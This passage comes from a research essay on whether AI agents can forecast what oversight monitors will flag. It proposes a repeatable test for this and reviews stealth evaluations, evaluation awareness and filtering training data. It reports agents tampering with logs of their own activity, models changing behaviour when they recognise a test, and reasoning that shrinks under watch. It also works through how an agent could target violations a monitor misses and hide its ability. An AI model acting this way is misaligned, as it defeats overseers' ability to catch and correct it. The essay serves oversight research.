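Several examples illustrate the third trend. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure in cheema's post is much lower, at 43%, probably because it counts only transcripts where the thought shaped a substantive choice. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought, which is a specific belief about what a monitor sees. Agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching.

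Knowing that somebody reads the text doesn't always lead to concealment. OpenAI also reported that Astra agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their written reasoning openly showed what they were doing. Perhaps they didn't expect anyone to read it, or never considered whether anyone would.

None of these trends shows whether models are getting better at judging how strict a monitor is. A model's forecasts can get worse as it becomes harder to monitor, because its true probability of being caught changes. Suppose a monitor catches an action 90% of the time when the agent has written out its plan and 50% of the time when it hasn't. An agent that always writes out its plan has a 90% chance of being caught. If its successor does so only 40% of the time, the chance falls to 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50%, or 66%. A successor that had learned about monitors from reports on older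 models might still expect 90% and hold back more than it needed to.

### Google DeepMind's tests

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues came closest to measuring whether a model can predict what a monitor would catch, in sixteen tests they used to argue that models were unable to scheme. They ran the tests on seven models available in 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the five stealth tests, the model had an official task, a secret second task, and a monitor or human who might notice. The models were instructed to be stealthy or break rules, so the results concern ability rather than propensity.

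Phuong and colleagues counted a test as passed if at least one model passed it. By that count, models passed two of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven situational awareness tests. The researchers concluded that these models did not pose a severe risk from scheming.

The results within the stealth group are more informative than the total. At least one model passed a test that required working out which of its messages a monitor checked, where the monitor was perfectly accurate on the messages it read. No model passed the test in which a fallible monitor read every message and the model had to judge what the monitor would miss. This fits the idea that a monitor's coverage is easier to learn than its errors, but the two tests can't establish it because they used different tasks and different human comparison groups.

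In another test, an agent handling customer complaints could work faster by breaking rules but risked a penalty from occasional checks. No model did substantially better than a simple program that always followed the rules. The models sometimes broke rules, but they handled complaints inefficiently and the checks caught some of the violations. An agent that forecast detection well would have broken rules only when the time saved outweighed the risk of a penalty. But the five people tested for comparison barely beat the best models, so the test may mostly have measured patience with a long, complicated task.

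Most of the situational awareness tests measured whether an agent could find and change a restriction in its own settings, such as a limit on output length, which has little to do with monitors. An agent could pass nearly all of the tests without being able to predict whether a monitor would flag its output.

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the conclusion extended only to the tested models' immediate successors. Phuong and colleagues expected models to pass most of the tests before becoming capable of scheming. Google DeepMind has since acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技, but monitorability is a different property from the one the tests measure, so this doesn't update either score. Phuong and colleagues published the tests, so anyone can rerun them, but newer models' training data may include information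 about them, which would make a higher score hard to interpret.

### What experts expect

In May 2026, seven months before its trend findings, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how oversight might fail. It combines a literature review and their own analysis with interviews of 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. The executive summary lists the interviewees who agreed to be named, but gives no method for choosing the 25.

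The study describes more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, presents the ratings of how likely and how serious these are as the AISI team's own judgements, not as a poll of the experts. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI research is fully automated. The highest severity means that a source of evidence would be substantially compromised with no clear fallback.

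The team was most concerned about the chain of thought, which it considers the most informative source a monitor can currently read. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* gives the example of new model designs that reason entirely in hidden internal states, which would severely weaken monitoring. Some models already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, which also makes oversight harder.

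Another of the listed causes is that future systems might keep updating their weights between sessions or store memories in a form that people can't read. This could directly improve their detection forecasts, because an agent could learn from thousands of a monitor's past decisions instead of only what it has seen in the current session.

The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning, whether watching actions is enough to prevent harm, and whether misbehaviour in honeypots is meaningful evidence. They also disagreed about whether a model trained to support oversight would keep doing so in real use. Writing in a personal capacity, Taylor called current oversight fairly decent and said the main threat to it was growing general capability, including situational awareness.

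Interviews like these are useful for finding mechanisms that nobody has measured yet and for showing where informed people disagree, but they are poor evidence of how likely something is. Even if AISI had chosen its 25 interviewees at random and 20 had agreed on a point, the share of all experts who agreed could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%. People at the same few companies also read the same results and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 people who formed their opinions independently.

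The study's general prediction has held up so far. In December, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. This was not an independent test, because the same institute made the prediction and chose what to measure. *Think Fast* was also too cautious. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that unwritten reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 30 minutes within months.

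People inside the companies expect the decline to continue. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, also at OpenAI, called the trend deeply worrying because monitoring the chain of thought has "no good substitute now". Both know unpublished results, so their views carry some weight, but they were talking about how much monitors can see. They have barely addressed how well an agent can predict a monitor.

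### Keeping details of oversight out of training data

If models learn about monitors mainly by reading about them, a developer could remove that text. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers remove details of how they train, test and oversee AI from the pretraining data of any model that might be dangerous. Cam expects this to make metagaming less useful, which could preserve developers' ability to catch misaligned behaviour for a while longer.

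Cam's examples show that models reason about such details. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 spontaneously considered how its actions in training could affect its later behaviour, and Mythos 5.2 reasoned in depth about how a particular reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens different behaviours. Public papers are a likely source of this knowledge, but the examples don't rule out others, such as the training itself. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models acted on what training documents had taught them about a grader, which is better evidence for part of the claim. But those experiments used thousands of purpose-made documents, while most real monitors have only a few public descriptions.

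Some of those descriptions are detailed. Anthropic's account of auto mode explains what the monitor reads and gives its error rates. A model that had learned these facts would predict that persuasive explanations make no difference, because the monitor never receives them. Filtering the training data could remove this advantage, but the model would still learn from ordinary text about computing that deleting a live database looks more dangerous than installing a package.

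A less informed agent also might not behave better. In the earlier example with 100 opportunities, the agent that knew only the true average risk never misbehaved, while the one that underestimated it misbehaved every time. The effect of filtering would depend on what an agent assumes about monitors when it has no information about them. An agent with a web browser could look up the missing details, unless the developer restricted its searches too.

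Filtering is feasible in other areas. Anthropic used it to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Its most accurate classifier required too much computation to run on all the data, so it used a smaller one that was almost as accurate, with an F1 of 0.94 instead of 0.96. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise method that removes individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents. This method reduced unwanted capabilities as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to useful ones. Neither project filtered out information about oversight, which may be harder to separate because it is scattered through ordinary machine learning papers, company announcements and news.

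The idea dates back to at least 2023. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), an essay also posted on LessWrong as *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, proposed removing text about models' inner workings and about methods for detecting misaligned AI. It argued that this might greatly improve safety with almost no loss of general ability.

The main objection is that the filtered model would be much less useful for safety research, which developers increasingly want AI to do. The essay proposes checking that the filtered model is safe before teaching it about alignment. The plan's safety then depends on that check, because immediately afterwards the model learns how people oversee it. A developer could instead keep a separate unfiltered model for research and monitoring, but training two models is expensive, and the unfiltered one would also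 need oversight.

Filtering could preserve openness or reduce it. If it works, researchers can keep publishing how monitors perform without informing the models that those monitors watch. If it works only partly, developers may publish less, and outsiders would find it harder to check their claims. People who asked a filtered model how companies oversee AI would also get worse answers.

Cam acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Geodesic, the group Cam works with, has begun experiments, but there are no results yet showing that a filtered model is worse at predicting a monitor or that it behaves better.

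### Flat self-knowledge and rising situational awareness

Studies of self-forecasting mostly found that stronger models did little or no better than weaker ones. Signs of situational awareness, however, have risen steeply. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when it was told it was in a benchmark. There are several ways both findings could be true, although they look inconsistent because self-knowledge seems to be part of situational awareness.

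The most likely explanation is that a model needs different information to recognise tests than to predict its own behaviour. The internet contains a great deal about how developers test AI models, so a model that learns more from its training data will recognise more tests. But that data can't show how often the new model will skip a failed check, because it was written before the model existed. It describes the model's predecessors, so the model's knowledge of itself may always be a generation behind.

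Researchers also score the two abilities differently. In studies of privileged access, a model gets no credit for knowledge that an outsider shares, whereas tests of situational awareness usually count such knowledge, including the general knowledge that improves with scale. Much of the rise in situational awareness scores might disappear under the stricter standard, because an outside model could probably recognise the same tests.

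Part of the rise could also come from models calling more conversations tests, whether or not they are, without getting better at recognising tests. Suppose an older model calls 60% of tests and 40% of ordinary conversations tests, and a newer model calls 96% of tests and 90% of ordinary conversations tests. A developer who looked only at the tests would see a large improvement, but the newer model would be worse at telling the two apart, with an AUROC of 0.53 compared with 0.60. Needham and colleagues found that models do answer "test" too often. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though, because OpenAI's reviewers found very little metagaming in ordinary use.

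The steepest rises involve models from late 2026, but the most thorough study of self-knowledge tested models only up to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 and allowed little or no reasoning. Self-knowledge might have begun to improve since then without anyone measuring it.

If the difference is real, an agent's poor self-knowledge protects a developer mainly when the agent makes its forecast at the start of a long job, and very little once the agent has written a command and is deciding whether to run it.

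## Designing a direct test and repeating it for each new model

In a direct test, researchers would ask a model how likely a monitor is to flag one of its outputs, run the monitor on that output, and compare the prediction with the monitor's decision. The design proposed below combines methods from studies of related abilities. Nobody has published results from such a test, and the worked example uses made-up numbers.

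Above all, the test shouldn't make a model better at getting past monitors. The model therefore does only harmless tasks and gains nothing if an output passes. It is never shown the monitor's decisions or trained on them.

### Tasks and forecasts

A good task has clear rules that the model sometimes breaks by accident. For example, the model could summarise meeting notes in 90 to 100 words without naming any participant or using any word from a list of banned jargon. A program can check all of these rules. The monitor is a language model that reads the summary and the rules, and it will sometimes miscount the words or overlook a name. The tester then records whether each output broke a rule and whether the monitor flagged it.

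Even strong models can be wrong about simple properties of their own output. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes a coding problem where Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its solution would call a built-in function from a given list, but only one of its five sampled solutions did. A program checked the solutions, so the model had no monitor's verdict to predict, but a tester could easily add a monitor.

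For each task, the tester would take four steps, starting a new session for each of the first three:

1. Give the model the task and save its output, without mentioning forecasts.
2. Show the model the task and a description of the monitor, and ask how likely the monitor is to flag the output that the model would write.
3. Show it the saved output as well, and ask again.
4. Run the monitor on the saved output and record its decision.

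Gondil also kept predictions and responses in separate sessions. The model's output can vary between runs, so the tester should collect several outputs for each task and compare the forecast from step 2 with all of them.

Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off, but a deployed agent could use reasoning to draft the output before forecasting. The tester should therefore run step 2 both with and without reasoning and report the results separately.

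The tester should also vary how much information the model gets about the monitor. Some prompts would give only the rules, while others would add the monitor's full instructions. If forecasts are much better with the full instructions, a developer has reason to keep those instructions out of public documents.

### Setting up the monitor

The tester has to choose the monitor's flagging threshold before the test begins. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Jev, a model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of prose. Used to detect ten kinds of misbehaviour, with one generic question for each benchmark, Jev had a median AUROC of 0.886. But its probabilities were often too high or too low overall, so a threshold that worked on one benchmark could fail on another. Guo and colleagues recommend fitting the threshold on ten labelled examples. A tester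 could do this for each type of task and then keep the threshold fixed.

Cases where Jev confidently disagreed with a benchmark's label also helped the researchers find faulty labels in three benchmarks. A tester should likewise read the outputs where the monitor and the rule-checking program disagree, in case the program is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose the tester collects 200 outputs and the monitor flags 60 of them. After seeing each output, the model gives a forecast of either 0.2 or 0.8.

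| Forecast | Broke a rule, flagged | Broke a rule, missed | Kept the rules, flagged | Kept the rules, not flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (120 outputs) | 10 | 10 | 2 | 98 | 12 |
| 0.8 (80 outputs) | 40 | 10 | 8 | 22 | 48 |

The model's Brier score is

(12 × 0.64 + 108 × 0.04 + 48 × 0.04 + 32 × 0.64) / 200 = 0.172.

A forecaster that gave 0.3 every time would score 0.21. Throughout their benchmark, Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a dummy predictor like this one, which uses only how often something happens, so a model gets credit only for information about particular cases. Here the model beats the dummy predictor by 0.038.

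The model's forecasts are too high. The monitor flagged only 10% of the outputs that the model forecast at 0.2 and 60% of those it forecast at 0.8. If the tester replaces these forecasts with 0.1 and 0.6, the Brier score improves to 0.15. The raw score measures how well the model predicts alone, and the recalibrated score measures how well it could predict with a record of its past errors. The tester should choose the corrections using half of the outputs and score them on the other half, because corrections look better than they are on the data used to choose them.

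Recalibration can be very effective. When Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary forecasts, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell to 0.01. Telling the model to look for bugs had reduced it only to 0.30.

Recalibration doesn't change the AUROC. There are 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs of one flagged and one unflagged output. The model ranks 5,184 of them correctly and gives both outputs the same forecast in another 2,832, each of which counts as half a correct ranking. The AUROC is therefore 6,600 / 8,400, or about 0.79.

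A forecaster that knew only which outputs broke a rule would have an AUROC of about 0.85, so this result alone doesn't show that the model knows much about the monitor. The tester also needs to compute the AUROC on just the 70 rule-breaking outputs. There it is 0.65, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.52 to 0.78. The model seems to know something about which violations the monitor misses, but the evidence is weak.

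The monitor caught 50 of the same 70 outputs, or 71%, but only 10 of the 20 that the model had rated at 0.2. An agent that used this knowledge to break rules only when its forecast was 0.2 would be caught about 50% of the time instead of 71%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

### Comparing the model with outsiders

Suppose an outside model sees the same tasks, outputs and description of the monitor, and its forecasts have an AUROC of 0.77. The tested model does better by only about 0.02, which is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A developer could get forecasts nearly as good from the outside model.

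A larger lead wouldn't prove self-knowledge either, because the tested model might just be a better forecaster. In one of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons, a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. The tester should therefore have two models, A and B, forecast flags on each other's outputs as well as their own. The average advantage from forecasting one's own outputs is

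½ × [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)].

If A scores 0.79 on its own outputs and 0.80 on B's, while B scores 0.70 on A's outputs and 0.71 on its own, the formula gives zero. A is the better forecaster by 0.09 on both sets of outputs, so its lead on its own outputs is not evidence that it knows itself better than B does.

*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* suggests another way to build a forecaster. The researchers asked a model follow-up questions about its answers and trained a simple linear predictor on the probabilities of its replies. It predicted whether the answers were correct, sometimes better than predictors that used the model's activations. A tester could train a similar one to predict the monitor's flags. The model's replies could contain self-knowledge missing from its stated forecasts, so this predictor wouldn't be fully independent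 of the model. If it did much better than those forecasts, the model would probably have self-knowledge that it wasn't reporting.

The tester should also ask the model how likely the monitor is to flag a capable AI agent's output on the same task. Blandfort and Pawar found that asking models this kind of general question predicted their behaviour about as well as asking them about themselves. If the same holds here, the forecasts a model makes before writing its output don't depend on self-knowledge. To control for this in forecasts made after the output, the tester can show the model the output without revealing which model wrote it.

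### The ceiling set by an inconsistent monitor

A monitor can give different verdicts on the same output. In one experiment in *Rating Roulette* (2025), a Qwen 3 model judged conversations three times each, and its three verdicts matched in only 61.3% of cases. Nobody can reliably predict a verdict that changes at random, so the tester needs to know how well a perfect forecaster could do.

If the monitor flags an output in a fraction q of runs, the best forecast is q, and its expected squared error is q(1 − q). Two runs on that output disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The best achievable Brier score is therefore half the share of outputs on which two runs disagree.

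In the worked example, the monitor might always flag 40 of the 200 outputs, never flag 120, and flag the other 40 half the time. Two runs would then disagree on about 20 outputs, or 10%. The best possible Brier score would be 0.05, and the best possible AUROC would be about 0.98. A forecaster could improve on the dummy predictor's Brier score of 0.21 by at most 0.16. The tested model improves on it by 0.06 after recalibration.

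If a monitor's yes-or-no decisions were as inconsistent as Qwen 3's verdicts, the best possible Brier score would be about 0.13, leaving a model much less room to show forecasting skill. The model could then look like a poor forecaster mainly because the monitor was inconsistent.

Two runs per output are enough to estimate this limit across the whole test, but not to estimate q for a single output. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran its judge models 50 times on each question and found that combining more than about 20 runs added little. For forecasts made before the model writes anything, the tester should compare verdicts on two different outputs from the same task, since the model can't predict which output it will produce.

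A monitor can be consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still be strongly biased, for instance towards whichever answer comes first. A consistent bias like this could make a monitor easier to predict for a model that has learned of it.

### Changing the monitor

The strongest evidence that a model can predict a particular monitor is that its forecasts change correctly when the monitor does. The tester would run two monitors with different instructions on the same outputs, then ask the model which monitor flagged each output they disagreed on. If there are 50 such outputs, a model that predicts only how bad an output looks would pick the right monitor for about 25 of them. If the model picks correctly for 35, or 70%, with an interval from roughly 57% to 83%, it has probably used its knowledge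 of the two monitors.

The tester should hold out some monitors, using them only for the final scores and not to develop the prompts. Otherwise the tester might settle on wording that happens to suit one monitor. At least one monitor should run on the same model as the agent, a case that existing experiments haven't covered.

### How many outputs the test needs

Small tests can't detect small differences. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC of 0.62 ran from 0.50 to 0.75. In the worked example, 200 outputs give an interval of about 0.72 to 0.85 for the model's AUROC of 0.79.

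The comparison with the outside model can be more precise than two separate tests would allow, because both models forecast the same outputs and an unusual batch affects both. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.032 and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the standard error of the difference is

0.032 × √(2 × (1 − ρ)).

With ρ at 0.5, the standard error is again 0.032, so the difference of 0.02 has an interval from about −0.04 to 0.08. The result is consistent with no advantage and with one large enough to matter. The tester would need about 4,000 outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02.

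The width of the interval also depends on how many outputs the monitor flags. If the monitor had flagged only 10 of the 200 outputs, the interval around an AUROC of 0.79 would extend about 0.13 on either side. The tester should therefore choose tasks hard enough that the monitor flags perhaps a fifth to a half of the outputs. Five outputs from one task also provide less information than five from different tasks. Guo and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related items when they calculated their intervals.

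### Ways the test could mislead

**Underreporting.** Models tend to describe themselves favourably, so a model may expect to follow the rules and predict too few flags. Asking for comparisons may help. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, the answers correlated at 0.22 with what the models did, compared with 0.04 for direct estimates. A tester could ask which of two outputs the monitor is more likely to flag, though this measures only ranking and not calibration.

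A model could also hide its ability on purpose, and comparisons wouldn't prevent that. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 would be suspicious, because a model needs some information to be wrong so consistently. A more careful model would answer at random, and its score would look the same as that of a model without the ability.

A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one unless the tester also checks for ability that the test missed. One possible check is to train a copy of the model to predict when the monitor will flag its outputs. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes a similar method, rewarding a model's predictions about its own behaviour according to their Brier score. If the copy becomes accurate after very few examples, the original probably had most of the ability already. This check breaks the rule against training on the monitor's decisions, so the tester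 should use a monitor that isn't protecting any system and never deploy the copy.

**Recognition of the test.** A model that is asked whether its output will be flagged learns that a monitor exists and that someone is interested in its forecasts. The test therefore can't show whether an agent would think about the monitor unprompted. A model that knows it is being tested could also write its outputs more carefully. The tester can check for this by comparing how often the model breaks the rules in the test and in ordinary use. If it breaks them in 35% of test outputs but in 50% of similar ordinary work, the test outputs aren't representative.

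In deployment, an agent that expects a flag may revise its work, which would make its original forecast wrong. Collecting forecasts and outputs in separate sessions prevents this, but also hides how the agent would use a forecast. For some tasks, the tester should therefore ask for the forecast and then the output in the same session. Suppose the number of flags per 200 outputs falls from 60 to 40. If rule-breaking outputs fall from 70 to about 45, the model has mostly become more careful. If they stay at 70, the model has shifted towards violations that the monitor misses, without anyone asking it to.

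Results from harmless tasks may not carry over to security monitoring, because a monitor that checks summaries has little in common with one that looks for data theft. Models may have read much more about security monitoring, which could improve their forecasts, but they may also be less willing to admit that they would do something harmful, which could make the forecasts worse.

Using a real monitor's past decisions would narrow this gap without requiring any new misbehaviour. The tester could show the model commands that agents ran in ordinary work and ask which ones the monitor blocked. At auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, the tester would need about 15,000 harmless commands to find 60 blocked ones. The test could include a larger share of blocked commands than occurs in practice, which wouldn't distort the AUROC but would make the Brier score misleading. Barkan and colleagues suggest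 measuring models' confidence in advance on tasks where they try to get past monitors. That would be more realistic, but it would involve asking for the behaviour this design avoids.

A developer could raise a model's score by training it on similar questions, but this would create the ability that the test was meant to detect. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve self-prediction in three open-weight models. In one version, the models were trained to predict how a judge would score their behaviour in a long conversation after someone had changed part of it, which is close to predicting a monitor's judgement. That training improved two of the models on other self-prediction tasks and made the third worse.

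Training a model to score badly would be no better, because the model might learn only to give bad answers. Developers should therefore not use the score as a training target, and testers should keep most of the tasks and monitors private.

### Repeating the test

To compare successive models, the tester has to hold most of the test constant and renew the parts that go out of date.

| Part of the test | What to do for each new model |
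|---|---|
| Core tasks, prompts, sampling settings and scoring code | Keep them the same |
| Main monitor | Keep the same weights, instructions and threshold |
| Archive of earlier outputs | Have every new model forecast flags on it |
| Private tasks | Replace some, and run the previous model on the new ones |
| Outside forecaster | Keep the original and add a current model |
| Monitor in actual use | Test the current version and report it separately |

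Keeping the monitor the same can be hard. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 2,377 student essays. All five version changes in the study made the grading stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model became unavailable partway through the study. A tester could avoid most of this problem by storing an open-weight monitor and running it locally.

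If the tester has to use a company's hosted model, regular checks can catch many changes to it. Sunkavalli found that rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of five shifts, and that detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays. A tester could rerun the monitor on a similar fixed set of outputs before each round. If the monitor's decisions had shifted, the tester would need to score the previous model again before comparing it with the new one.

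The archive of earlier outputs separates better forecasting from changes in what models write, because the old and new models forecast the same flags. On its own outputs, a new model might break fewer rules, which alone would change its scores. Suppose its Brier score is 0.05, compared with 0.172 for its predecessor. If the monitor flags only 5% of the new model's outputs, a dummy predictor that always gave 0.05 would score 0.0475, so the new model's forecasts are slightly worse than the dummy predictor's, even though its score is lower than its predecessor's.

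### What to report

For each model, the tester should report the following, with intervals and with separate results for forecasts made before and after the output:

- the number of tasks, outputs, flags and broken rules, and how often the model refused to give a forecast
- the Brier score, raw and recalibrated, next to the dummy predictor's score and the best achievable one
- the AUROC for all outputs and for rule-breaking outputs alone
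- the difference between the model and each control
- how often the model correctly picked which of two monitors flagged an output
- the monitor's catch rate on the violations that the model thought least likely to be flagged

Developers don't currently publish anything like this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes five indicators that developers should disclose for each model. These cover outside access to the chain of thought and details of the model's architecture, how readable the reasoning is, whether it reflects what the model actually computed, how much harmful behaviour evades the monitor, and how much the chain of thought helps the monitor. None of them measures whether the model can predict what the monitor will catch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some of the five but not all, and their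 methods differ too much for easy comparison.

Davies and Bearman deliberately don't prescribe particular tests, so that developers can use the best available methods and have less opportunity to game the results. But a series of detection forecasts needs a fixed method, because a change of method could look like a change in the model. Keeping the tasks private would reduce the risk of gaming. An outside body, such as AISI, could hold them. Davies and Bearman similarly suggest that independent evaluators with deeper access should repeat their audit.

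### When to review a safety claim

A developer might claim that an agent is safe to deploy because the monitor catches at least 60% of its violations. In the worked example, the overall catch rate of 71% supports this claim, but the 50% catch rate on the violations that the model rated least likely to be flagged does not. The developer should review the claim if the catch rate on that group is below 60%, or if the test is too small to rule out a rate below 60%.

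Other results should prompt a review even if the average catch rate hasn't changed:

- The model's AUROC on rule-breaking outputs rises clearly above its predecessor's, which means that it has got better at telling which violations the monitor misses.
- It can tell two monitors apart when earlier models couldn't. A developer who relied on keeping the monitor's instructions secret should then check whether the model already knows them.
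- Its forecasts before a task become nearly as good as those after it, so it could plan around the monitor from the start.
- It predicts flags on its own outputs clearly better than outside models do, so the developer can no longer rely on those models to find the same gaps.
- Its stated forecasts get much worse while its choices between outputs stay accurate, which could be a sign of concealment.
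- Flags fall when the model makes a forecast first, but broken rules don't.

After a review, the developer could strengthen the monitor where the model expects to go unnoticed, add random checks, or restrict what the agent may do. The developer should decide in advance which results would delay a release. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI reported a substantial drop in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and still released the model, so publishing a bad result may not be enough to delay a release.
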